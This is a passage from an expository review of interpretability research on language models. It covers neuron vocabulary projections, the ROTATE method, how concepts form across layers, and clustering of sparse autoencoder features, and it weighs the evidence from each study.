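*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) revises this conclusion for late layers. The study examined how each neuron affects token scores across the whole vocabulary in five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in their random seed. After about the middle of the network, neurons that raise the scores of a small set of related tokens became increasingly common. At the very end, the balance shifted suddenly towards neurons that lower the scores of such a set. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern.

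The suppressing neurons were active far more often when the next token was one they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years tended to be active just before a year. The study's explanation is that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and reduce the model's confidence. GPT-2 has many neurons that promote years and many that suppress them, and their combined estimate may be more reliable than any single neuron's.

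Gerstner and Schütze found a similar change with depth in 12 models with gated neurons. They compared the direction each neuron reads with the direction it writes. In early-middle layers, the two directions tend to be similar, so a neuron that responds to a "review" direction often adds more of it. In later layers, neurons more often write the opposite of what they read. A neuron can also respond to one concept and write a related one, such as "Dublin" for "Ireland". This comparison uses only the weights, so it doesn't show how often the neurons are active or how much they change the output.

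### Changing what neurons write

If a value vector promotes its theme, increasing its activation should change the model's text. Geva and colleagues chose ten value vectors in GPT-2 whose top tokens included words such as "thanks", "safe" and "peaceful", and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Doing the same with ten vectors sampled from those that an automatic filter had rated non-toxic reduced the share only to 52.7%, so the tokens' coherent theme mattered. The intervention also made GPT-2 somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

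As with reversing attention heads, this doesn't show how much the model normally relies on these vectors. Ablation gives more direct evidence. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), Hong, Yu and colleagues used vocabulary projection to find hundreds of "concept vectors" in two open models. Each is a single vector in a model's weights that represents a specific concept. Existing methods for making a model forget a concept hardly changed these vectors and mostly stopped the model from using them. Ablating a concept vector removed the model's knowledge of that concept, so a single neuron can be essential for some concepts. These neurons aren't typical, though, since Hong and colleagues looked for vectors that clearly represent one concept.

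Many tasks depend on many neurons working together. Earlier research on arithmetic found neurons that follow simple rules, such as promoting results within a certain range or with certain digits. Suppose one neuron promotes numbers from 140 to 149 and another promotes numbers that end in 7. Because the factors from different neurons multiply, the two neurons together promote 147 the most, although neither promotes only that number.

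In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested such neurons in three Llama-3 models. They wrote the same calculations as equations, Python code and word problems, and identified the later-layer neurons that mattered most in all three formats. Replacing the activations of these shared neurons with averages severely damaged the models' arithmetic, while replacing those of equally many random neurons had little effect.

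Naganna and colleagues then took problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, whereas copying random neurons corrected almost none. The copied activations may already have contained the answer, so the experiment shows that these neurons can deliver the right answer but is weaker evidence about why the model failed in the other format.

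### Neurons with several unrelated themes

Neurons are hard to interpret one at a time, mainly because many of them combine unrelated themes. One neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it promotes words about parents, such as "mother" and "father", and suppresses words about riding and mechanics. Superposition is one possible explanation. A single label can't describe such a neuron, and a list of its top tokens may show only the strongest theme.

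Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how often people can interpret single neurons. For each of 50 random neurons from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, an annotator read the ten texts that activated it most strongly. The annotator found a clear pattern for 14 neurons, of which six responded to surface details such as a particular word and eight to broader concepts. The result was similar for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, with clear patterns in 15 out of 50. However, the annotator was one of the paper's authors, and a neuron without a visible pattern doesn't necessarily respond to several themes.

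Ye and colleagues also had a language model describe each neuron or feature and then predict when it would be active. The predictions scored 0.71 for single neurons, 0.78 for SAE features and 0.68 for neurons with random weights, so by this measure trained neurons were only slightly easier to describe than random ones. When they kept only the ten most active neurons at each token, the score for trained neurons rose to 0.77. Weak activity that has little to do with a neuron's main themes may therefore explain part of the lower score.

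### Splitting a neuron with ROTATE

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's vector into several directions, or "vocabulary channels", each with its own theme. ROTATE needs only the model's weights, not any text.

The method relies on kurtosis, which measures how much a distribution is dominated by extreme values. For a vector c, ROTATE calculates the score of every token in the vocabulary and then

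kurtosis(c) = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution. If 10 out of 1,000 tokens have a score of 1 and the rest have a score of 0, it is about 95. If half of them have a score of 1, it is −2. A vector that strongly affects a few tokens and does not affect the rest therefore has high kurtosis.

In Llama-2-7B, the concept vectors that Hong and colleagues had found had a higher median kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers. In OLMo-7B, the figure was 95%. This comparison somewhat favours kurtosis, because Hong and colleagues also used vocabulary projection to find the vectors. But training also contributes to high kurtosis. In a newer OLMo model, kurtosis was close to zero before training and rose sharply early in training.

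High kurtosis isn't enough by itself, because a search for it could end at a direction that has nothing to do with the neuron. For a neuron with vector n, ROTATE therefore looks for a channel c that minimises

loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis(c)) + 1 − cos(n, c)

The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the rest penalises channels that point away from the neuron's own vector. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

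ROTATE changes the direction of n without changing its length. It learns a vector a and calculates

c = n − 2 × (n · a) / (a · a) × a

For example, if n = (1, 0) and a = (1, −1), then c = (0, 1). Strictly speaking, this is a reflection, and a rotation would require two reflections. One is enough because a single reflection can turn n into any other vector of the same length. Avrahamy and colleagues found that using two made almost no difference.

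After finding a channel, ROTATE masks the tokens with the most extreme scores, so they no longer count towards kurtosis, and starts again from the original vector. It does this up to 50 times. Without masking, the search kept returning to the same theme. After 20 rounds, the channels accounted for 78% of the length of the neuron's vector with masking and 19% without it. Subtracting each channel from the vector, much as matching pursuit does with tokens when applied to attention heads, worked less well than masking. When Avrahamy and colleagues repeated the procedure from different random starting points, it found largely the same channels.

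### How well the channels describe a neuron

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. They first had a language model describe each channel based on its top tokens and the texts that activated it most. To measure whether the description was faithful, they had a language model write 40 texts that fitted it and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the texts that fitted.

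To measure completeness, they took texts that strongly activated the neuron and found the channel that best matched each text. They then asked another language model to pick that channel's description from a set of five. For comparison, they ran both tests on the SAE features most similar to the neuron's vector.

| Model and layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, best SAE | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, best SAE |
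|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Random channels scored between 0.17 and 0.25 for faithfulness and 0.20 for completeness. ROTATE did better than the SAEs in every comparison, but those SAEs were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to split up neurons. In both Gemma layers, more than half of ROTATE's channels failed the faithfulness test. The completeness test was also fairly lenient. Its four wrong descriptions came from other neurons, so the judge could choose correctly without being able to tell apart the themes of a single neuron.

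Avrahamy and colleagues tested more directly whether a neuron's channels are separate by removing one channel from its gate vector. The neuron's activation fell to almost zero on texts that matched the removed channel and stayed about the same on texts that matched others. Some of the fall was inevitable, since they had matched each text to the channel it aligned with most. The lack of change on the other texts is better evidence that the channels are separate.

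Researchers inserted an enlarged copy of the vector that a neuron writes into a prompt, in place of a token's embedding, and let the model generate text from it. Removing a channel from the vector reduced the share of that channel's tokens in the text by 87–90%. Removing a different channel increased that share by 14–24% on average, though with wide variation. The model can therefore read separate themes from one vector. This doesn't show that the neuron promotes each of those themes in normal use, when the vector enters at a later layer and is much smaller.

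A neuron may do little to directly promote many of its channels' top tokens. For 20 gate vectors in Gemma-2-2B-it, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens ranked outside the top 200 for the neuron's whole vector, and their median rank was about 122,000 out of 256,000. This suggests that ordinary vocabulary projection of a gate vector misses much of what activates the neuron. Direct promotion depends on a token's score under the whole vector that the neuron writes. If those vectors show the same pattern, many of a channel's tokens would get almost no direct promotion.

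Channels can also explain neurons whose activation changes sign. One neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it had an activation of 2.8 on code that compares numbers and −4.5 on a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817". A positive activation promotes words such as "negative" and "positive", while a negative activation reverses the whole vector and promotes "until", "wasn't" and "wait". Someone who looked only at the top of the neuron's token list would miss this second group.

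### What vocabulary projection misses

The poor fit between early layers and the unembedding may also limit ROTATE. In Llama-3.1-8B, the faithfulness of ROTATE's channels was about 0.50 in layers 4 and 8 and 0.71 in layer 18. GPT-2 and Gemma-2 use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, so even early vectors can resemble particular tokens. But an early vector that resembles "coffee" may just record that coffee was mentioned rather than promote the word.

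Some concepts have no token of their own. If a neuron wrote a direction for promises that the speaker doesn't intend to keep, the projection could return only loosely related words, such as "promise" or "lie", and a reader might easily mislabel the neuron.

Other neurons don't have a theme. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that has one of the largest weight vectors in the model but almost no direct effect on the score of any token, so a list of its top tokens would not show what it does. When the researchers increased the neuron's activation, layer normalisation shrank the rest of the residual stream vector. This made the model's token scores more equal and its predictions less certain, while the ranking of the correct token hardly changed.

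Even a clear and accurate list covers only a vector's direct effect. A vector written in layer 5 might slightly raise the score of "coffee", but a neuron in layer 12 might respond to the same direction by promoting "breakfast", and one in the last layer might suppress "coffee". To measure what later layers do with a vector, researchers have to change the activation of the neuron that writes it and run the rest of the model, or trace the chain of features from that neuron to the output.

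## How a concept takes shape from layer to layer

A concept usually becomes readable over several layers. Some information about it is usually available after the first few, and later layers add more, often along different directions. Researchers roughly agree that early layers assemble words, middle layers represent topics and other abstract properties, and the last layers prepare the next token. The boundaries between these stages are less certain because they depend on how researchers measure them.

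### Measuring a concept at each layer

Researchers who want to find a concept often pick the layer where a probe or a difference of means works best, but this doesn't show how the concept formed. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, follows it through the whole model. Take a set of texts that express a concept, such as certainty, and a matched set that do not. Let m₁(l) and m₀(l) be the average residual stream vectors of the two sets after layer l, at the last token of each text. The separation at that layer is

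S(l) = |m₁(l) − m₀(l)| / spread(l)

where spread(l) is the square root of the total variance within each set, averaged over the two sets. The directional stability is

DS(l) = d(l) · d(l − 1)

where d(l) is the difference m₁(l) − m₀(l), scaled to length 1. DS(l) is therefore the cosine between the concept's directions at successive layers, and it is close to 1 if the direction has hardly changed.

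If the means are 6 apart and the spread is 3, the separation is 2. Suppose the next layer leaves the means 6 apart but adds unrelated information that raises the spread to 6. The separation falls to 1, but the concept may be as easy to read as before if the new variation lies in other directions. Henry therefore treats S(l) as a convenient stand-in for how well a linear classifier could do.

Directional stability can also fall without any loss of information. Because layers add to the residual stream, the new difference between the means is the old difference plus the difference between the means of the layer's output. If the old difference is (1, 0) and the layer adds (0, 2), the new difference is (1, 2). The cosine between old and new is only 0.45, but a later neuron that reads the first coordinate still receives the same signal.

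### Concept Allocation Zones

Henry calculated separation curves in 35 models for seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. The models came from eight families and had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 250 pairs of texts for each concept. Many of the curves had more than one peak. Henry cut each curve at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks and called each segment a Concept Allocation Zone. Each concept had an average of 2.20 zones per model.

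In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, the separation for temporal order peaked at layers 4 and 12. Ablating the concept's direction reduced the separation by 46.5% in the earlier zone and 77.5% in the later one. An ablation at a later layer leaves the model fewer layers to rebuild the distinction, so the larger drop doesn't show that the later zone matters more. The test is also partly circular, because it removes the same difference between means that S(l) measures.

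The directions at an early and a late peak were mostly different. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.12 and 0.41, depending on the concept, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The directions at both peaks had a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with the embeddings of related words, although Henry had predicted that early peaks would reflect individual words and late ones combinations of words.

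By construction, the first zone starts at the first layer and the last zone ends at the last layer, so every layer belongs to a zone. For causation in GPT-2 XL, a single zone spans all 48 layers. The number of zones depends on how large a peak must be to count. For the seven concepts in GPT-2 XL, a threshold of 10% of the maximum separation gives 7 zones in total, and a threshold of 0.5% gives 10.

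Henry did the study alone and retracted several of its claims in the second version, from August 2026. The average number of zones fell from 3.4 to 2.20. In the first version, Henry counted one of seven predictions as supported and another as partly supported, but the second version confirms none of them. One prediction was that concepts peak in a similar order in different models. The median rank correlation was 0.47 in the first version and 0.05 in the second. It is 0.43 if Henry identifies each concept's main zone by its tallest peak instead of by a combined score, so the result depends on a seemingly minor choice.

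In the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, the best place to suppress a concept without damaging the model's other abilities was after the zone, not in the middle of it as Henry had predicted. Suppression worked about equally well across the layers after the concept had formed, and interventions in late layers did the least damage. In a small test on next-token predictions, ablation at the peaks had no more effect than ablation at matched control layers.

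### How a concept's direction changes

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), a companion study, compares a concept's direction at the first and last layers of each zone. Across 17 concepts in 29 models (493 combinations), the average cosine was 0.285. To check how much of this change was noise, Henry split the texts in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer. The two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970, so noise explains little of the change. This check somewhat understates the noise, because it uses the layer with the highest separation, and estimates at the start of a zone are probably noisier.

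The average of 0.285 also depends on how the method divides the model into zones, since directions change more over long zones than over short ones. The largest single-layer change depends much less on zone length. At the layer where it occurs, the cosine with the previous layer averaged about 0.62.

Henry describes the direction as settling by the end of the zone. The evidence is that the directions at a zone's last layer and at the next layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.828, among zones that ended before the model's last layer. This comparison spans only one layer step, so it can't show that the direction stays the same in later layers.

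If directions settle, reading or ablating them after the zone should work better than doing so at its peak. Ablating just after the zone removed more of the final separation than ablating at the peak in 341 of the 493 combinations. But when Henry compared these layers with others at a similar depth, ablating just after the zone removed more in only 263 combinations, which is close to chance. The advantage came from intervening later, whether or not the direction had settled.

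The directions that represent a group of concepts can change from layer to layer while their arrangement relative to one another stays the same, provided they all rotate together. This may be why the arrangement of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is stable from early-middle to late layers.

### How the first layers assemble words

Neither of Henry's studies separates the contributions of attention and feed-forward layers. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, do so for the simpler problem of how a model combines pieces of a word. They took English words that normally have their own token, split them in two, and compared how Llama-2-7B represented the split and whole words near its last layer. The representations were similar for "po" + "or" and "poor", with a cosine of 0.91, but not for "err" + "or" and "error", with a cosine of 0.48.

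These two words end in the same piece, so any difference between them at that position has to come through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of the second block's attention layer from the successful word into the failed one. When the model processed "err" + "or", this closed 53% of the gap to "poor" on average. Copying the same layer's output between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" had about an eighth of the effect.

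Other pairs shared their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both began with "fo". Attention brings nearly the same information to the second piece in both words, and copying its output closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the output of the feed-forward layer in the same block closed 53%. The attention heads therefore send a signal about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the current one. The signal is still far from a representation of the whole word, since the outputs of the three most important heads had an average cosine of just 0.053 with the whole word's embedding.

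Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in 12 models from eight families, and this process took place within the first 6–30% of layers. All the words they tested also exist as single tokens, so words that always span several tokens could behave differently.

### Tracing features to their source

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, trace sparse autoencoder (SAE) features through every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They take a feature from the residual stream after a layer and compare its direction with those of all SAE features at three earlier points: the residual stream before the layer, the layer's attention output and its feed-forward output. The highest cosine similarity at each point suggests where the feature came from.

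| Best match in the earlier residual stream | Best match in attention or feed-forward output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The feature already existed and passed through |
| High | High | The layer modified an existing feature |
| Low | High | The layer created the feature |
| Low | Low | Unclear |

Laptev and colleagues repeat this from layer to layer to build a graph of a feature's history. To check the method, they recorded which of a feature's matches were active at the same time as the feature on general web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code. The cosines predicted these patterns fairly well.

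The origins of features changed with depth. In layers 0–5, many features had no active match, or their only active match was in the earlier residual stream. The mix of origins was fairly stable in layers 6–15. From layer 16, a growing share of features came from the earlier residual stream alone, and after layer 18 fewer came from the feed-forward layer alone. So later layers seem to create fewer new features and pass on more existing ones.

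Few features came from attention. Laptev and colleagues trained the attention SAEs themselves and warn that this training could explain the result, although a Llama model showed a somewhat similar pattern. The small share from attention is also consistent with the experiment on split words, where attention sent a weak signal and the feed-forward layer produced most of the final representation.

Laptev and colleagues then removed a feature's matches to see whether the feature itself became inactive. Removing the closest match was much more effective at deactivating the feature than removing a random one of the five closest, so cosine similarity carries causal information. When a feature had several active matches, removing one had less effect, presumably because the others could still produce the feature.

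The graphs can also collect features of one theme from different layers. To suppress scientific topics, Laptev and colleagues started with ten features, ranging from one for gravity in layer 3 to one for particle physics in layer 24, and traced the features related to them. Weakening these related features across many layers suppressed the theme better than weakening only the original ten. However, they tested this only on continuations of a single prompt about theoretical physics.

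### One SAE for all layers

Matching features between separate SAEs is difficult because each SAE may divide the same information differently. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by training a single SAE on the residual stream vectors from every layer. They expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active in later layers, since layers add to the residual stream and rarely need to erase anything.

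Lawson and colleagues found that, for a given token, a feature was often active at only one layer, but that layer differed between tokens. For example, a feature might be active at layer 5 on one token and at layer 9 on another. They measured how spread out a feature's activity was across layers by taking the variance of the layers at which it was active, weighted by its activation. This variance is zero if the feature is active at a single layer.

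The study covered eight models, including five Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B. Across 10 million tokens, variance within individual features made up 54–88% of the total variance in the layers at which features activated, so most features were not tied to a particular depth. For a single token, a feature's variance was only about 1–10% of its variance across all tokens.

One explanation is that each layer stores information in a slightly different format. Lawson and colleagues tested this by applying a tuned lens to every layer's vectors. Features then stayed active across somewhat more layers for a single token, but the overall pattern was the same. The method may also make features seem shorter-lived than they are. This SAE keeps only the 32 strongest features for each vector, so a feature can drop out when 32 others become stronger, even if its own signal is still there.

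Earlier research with separate SAEs found that most residual stream features change little from one layer to the next. The two results are partly compatible, because matching each feature to the closest one in the next layer can follow a direction that turns slightly at every layer, whereas a feature in the shared SAE has one fixed direction. After several layers, a different feature in the shared SAE may fit the vector better. Henry's results, which concern differences of means rather than SAE features, also suggest that directions turn.

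### Features that are active on many tokens

Most SAE features are active on few tokens, but some, called dense features, are active on more than 10%. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features are just a by-product of SAE training. They removed the dense features' directions from Gemma 2 2B's last-layer activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned far fewer dense features than an SAE trained on activations with the same number of other directions removed. Dense features therefore reflect something in the residual stream itself.

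The content of dense features changes with depth. In early layers, many track structure, such as the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, or whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. In middle layers, some track the current topic. These often come in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the active feature switches when the text changes subject. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

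When Sun and colleagues steered with such a pair, the model's text often moved towards the topic that the chosen feature had tracked in that prompt. They had a language model judge which of the two features the new text resembled more. For the most effective pairs, the judge was unsure in 2–5% of cases when the examples it saw came from the same prompt, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. The features may therefore mark whichever topic is current rather than a fixed theme. If so, a label based on a single text could easily be wrong for other texts.

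In the last layers, dense features mostly concern the output. About a fifth of the dense features at layer 25 (21 of them) raised or lowered the scores of tokens that begin with a particular letter. Others affected how certain the prediction was, much like the neuron in GPT-2 medium that acts through layer normalisation.

Sun and colleagues also compared the subspaces that the dense features span at each layer. Layers 0–4 were similar to one another, as were layers 10–22, and the last few layers differed from both groups. This supports a division into stages, but the labels for those stages are incomplete because Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features.

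### When a concept becomes readable

How early a concept appears to form depends partly on what researchers measure. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness at each layer and looked for the layer where the score for each concept rose most steeply. In Gemma-2-2B, this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has fewer layers, it was layer 14 for toxicity and layer 1 for truthfulness.

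They then traced which features contributed to each score. Two features in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, which respond to insults and slurs, accounted for most of the toxicity signal. Much of the relevant information was thus present 22 layers before the steepest rise. The set of contributing features changed rapidly from layer to layer at first, but from around layers 8–12 onwards the overlap between neighbouring layers was about 0.9. The rise at layer 22 may therefore come mostly from the existing signal getting stronger. The score is a dot product with the residual stream vector, whose length generally grows with depth, so part of the rise could also come from that growth.

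A strong concept score doesn't mean that the next token depends on the concept. At layer 22, Palit and colleagues ablated the features that contributed to the toxicity score but not to the next token. The average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the predicted token never changed. Ablating the features that contributed only to the next token changed it every time, while the average score fell only to 101.8. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where ablating the features that contributed only to the score changed the predicted token in 25% of cases.

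Other studies produce different curves for how readable concepts are at each depth:

| Study | What it measures | How it changes with depth |
|---|---|---|
| *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) | Share of a concept's activations that exceed almost all activations without it | Rises in early and middle layers, then often levels off |
| Lee and colleagues | Success of probing and steering in earlier studies | Often highest in the middle |
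| *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) | How many of about 175 concepts the method can discover | High near the embedding, lowest at 22–33% of depth, then recovers |
| *Capsule Lens* (2026) | How cleanly concepts separate from one another | Generally falls in later layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B |

These results may all be correct, because a concept can become easier to distinguish from ordinary text while becoming more entangled with other concepts. The results also depend on thresholds. In *The Signs Were Always There*, the average detection score stayed within a narrow band at every depth, but the number of concepts the method could discover fell and then rose.

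### Early, middle and late layers

The studies agree most about the beginning and end of the network. The first layers combine pieces of words and represent position and grammar. The last layers are more involved in producing the output. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that, in 11 models, neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and become more common in later layers, until neurons that suppress tokens outnumber them. This matches the late shift towards suppression in GPT-2 and Pythia.

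The two studies agree less about the middle layers. For Gemma 2 2B, Laptev and colleagues place a boundary between layers 15 and 16, where features increasingly begin to pass through unchanged. Sun and colleagues find no such break, since the dense features span similar subspaces from layer 10 to layer 22. Laptev and colleagues trace where features come from, while Sun and colleagues examine which directions the most common ones occupy, so there is no strong reason to expect the same boundary. Where their findings agree, they are not fully independent, because both studies use Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the same model.

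Separately trained SAEs can also make features appear to change between layers. If the SAE for layer 5 has one feature for cinema and the SAE for layer 6 has separate ones for horror and comedy, the horror and comedy features may look new even if the residual stream has hardly changed. Sun and colleagues attribute some brief increases in the number of dense features in early layers to such variation between SAEs.

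Methods that read predictions from early layers have a similar problem. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), early layers favour frequent tokens as a first guess, and later layers refine this guess using the context. But early vectors don't fit the unembedding well, and training a translation to match the final prediction can push it towards frequent tokens when a vector contains little usable information. The first guess could therefore come partly from the translation.

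The best layer for a concept can also change with the choice of texts. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), a study of mathematical concepts in four models, repeatedly calculated the best layer using random halves of the texts. For R1-Qwen-32B, it was layer 24 in 10 of the 30 repetitions and layer 60 in the other 20. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was always between layers 23 and 25. When many layers perform almost equally well, as they did in this study, small differences between texts can move the best layer a long way.

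Simple word statistics separated the mathematical concepts better than the layers' activations did. The activations ranked the texts differently, so they were not just a copy of these statistics. But a concept can be readable at some layer because texts about it contain characteristic words, even if the model has not yet combined those words into anything more abstract. To rule this out, researchers would need texts that use the same words but differ in whether they involve the concept.

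## Groups of features found with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features often form recognisable groups. For example, features for landmarks in San Francisco point in similar directions, and features for mathematics and computer code tend to be active in the same documents. But such a group may partly reflect how the SAE divides up activations. The choice of SAE often affects where the group's boundaries fall and whether a feature exists for its general theme. We can be more confident that a group reflects the model itself if we also find it with other SAEs or without one, and if changing it affects the output as expected.

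### Angles and joint activity

Researchers can group SAE features by the angles between their dictionary directions, which requires only the SAE's weights. They can also run the model on many texts and count how often two features are active on the same token or in the same passage. These two counts can produce different groups, because features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" may rarely be active on the same token but often be active in the same passage. Researchers also group features by their role in producing a particular output.

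Raw counts favour features that are active almost everywhere. The phi coefficient corrects for this. For features A and B, let n₁₁ be the number of passages in which both are active, n₁₀ the number with only A, n₀₁ the number with only B, and n₀₀ the number with neither. Then

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(a(N − a) × b(N − b))

where N is the total number of passages, and a and b are the numbers in which A and B are active. Phi is 1 if the features are always active in the same passages, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they tend to avoid each other.

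Suppose that a "cinema" feature is active in 20 out of 100 passages and a "horror" feature in 10:

| | Horror active | Horror inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema active | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Cinema inactive | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

φ = (8 × 78 − 12 × 2) / √(20 × 80 × 10 × 90) = 600 / 1,200 = 0.5

If the two features were unrelated, we would expect both to be active in two passages, and phi would be 0. A simpler measure is the share of passages in which both features are active or both are inactive. This share is 86% in the table, but it would be 74% even if the features were unrelated, because both are usually inactive.

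Phi tends to understate the link between a general feature and a rarer, more specific one. Even if every passage about horror were also about cinema, phi would be only 0.67, because cinema also appears without horror. The overlap coefficient, which divides the number of passages with both features by the number with the rarer one, would be 1.

### Early maps of neighbourhoods and families

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The features closest in angle to the Golden Gate Bridge feature included Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and tourist attractions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. Around an immunology feature, they found separate clusters for vaccines,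 weakened immune systems and particular diseases, with legal immunity some distance from all of them. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that related features can lie close together but not how often they do.

The neighbourhoods also lack features for some concepts the model knows. Claude could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Concepts that were rare in the training text were less likely to have their own feature. The SAE may still represent such a concept by combining other features. For instance, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

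In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) found "feature families", in which a frequent, general parent feature is linked to rarer, more specific children. They connected features that were often active on the same text, kept the strongest connections that formed a tree, and directed each connection from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one. For astronomy papers, a parent and child were typically active together about 11 times as often as two children in the smallest SAE, and 7 times as often in the largest. For machine learning papers, the ratios were only 2.4 and 1.2.

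The method partly accounts for these ratios, because a frequent feature co-occurs with most other features more often than a rare one does. The SAEs also took embeddings of paper abstracts as input, one vector per abstract, rather than residual stream activations, so the study is only indirect evidence about how a language model groups concepts between its layers.

### The mathematics and code lobe

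Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, measured how well groups based on joint activity match groups based on angles. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and used a layer-12 SAE with about 16,000 features. They split up to 1,024 tokens from each document into blocks of 256 and recorded which features were active in each block. They then calculated phi for every pair of features and applied spectral clustering, which divides a network into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The clustering did not use the features' directions.

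Researchers grouped features that tended to be active together and called the groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain. When they divided the features into two lobes, one was mostly active on mathematics and code and the other on ordinary English. With three lobes, the English lobe mostly split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long texts such as scientific papers. Features in the same lobe tended to lie close together on a two-dimensional map of the features' directions. Grouping the features by four other measures of joint activity also produced a lobe for mathematics and code.

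Li and colleagues then tested whether this match could be due to chance. They clustered the features again using only cosine similarity and measured how well a feature's group in one clustering predicted its group in the other. The result was 954 standard deviations above the result with shuffled labels. They also trained a linear classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. On features held out from training, its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers trained on random directions.

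These numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how close the match is. With 16,000 features, even a weak relationship can be many standard deviations from zero. The tests also can't show whether the match comes from the model or from the SAE, because the directions and the joint activity both come from the same SAE. A more demanding control would be an SAE trained on the activations of a model with random weights.

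The arrangement of features varied with depth. Li and colleagues split the variation among the dictionary directions into independent components, ordered from largest to smallest. A component's variance fell roughly as a power of its rank, with an exponent of −0.24 in layer 0, −0.47 in layer 12 and −0.25 in layer 24. At these rates, the 100th component has about 33% of the variance of the first in layer 0, but 11% in layer 12. The directions are therefore concentrated in fewer dimensions in the middle of the model. Features with similar directions were also more likely to be active together in layer 12 than in layer 0. Many early features represent single tokens, and similar tokens don't always appear in the same passage.

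Angles can also reflect properties unrelated to a theme. When Li and colleagues searched the dictionary for analogies, such as Austria to Vienna and Switzerland to Bern, they found mostly noise. In the model's layer 0 activations, they found that the differences between paired words mainly reflected word length. After they used a projection to remove such distractions, the differences for pairs with the same relation aligned much better. Some of this improvement was inevitable, because they chose the projection to separate the relations.

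### Larger dictionaries split features

A feature in a small SAE often becomes several more specific features in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest Claude SAE corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The number of features in a group is therefore a poor measure of how finely the model itself divides a theme. Larger SAEs can also add concepts that smaller ones miss. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in the two larger SAEs but no counterpart near the San Francisco feature in the smallest.

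Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied how an SAE's size affects groups of features that are active together. They linked features that were active on the same token and measured the strength of each link with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens where both features are active divided by the number where at least one is. They then removed weak links until no cluster had more than 200 features. In GPT-2 small, they compared SAEs with 768 to 49,152 features. As the SAEs grew, clusters became smaller and less common, and fewer pairs of features were active together more often than expected by chance. Many clusters may therefore exist because a small SAE has to combine several coarse features to describe one token.

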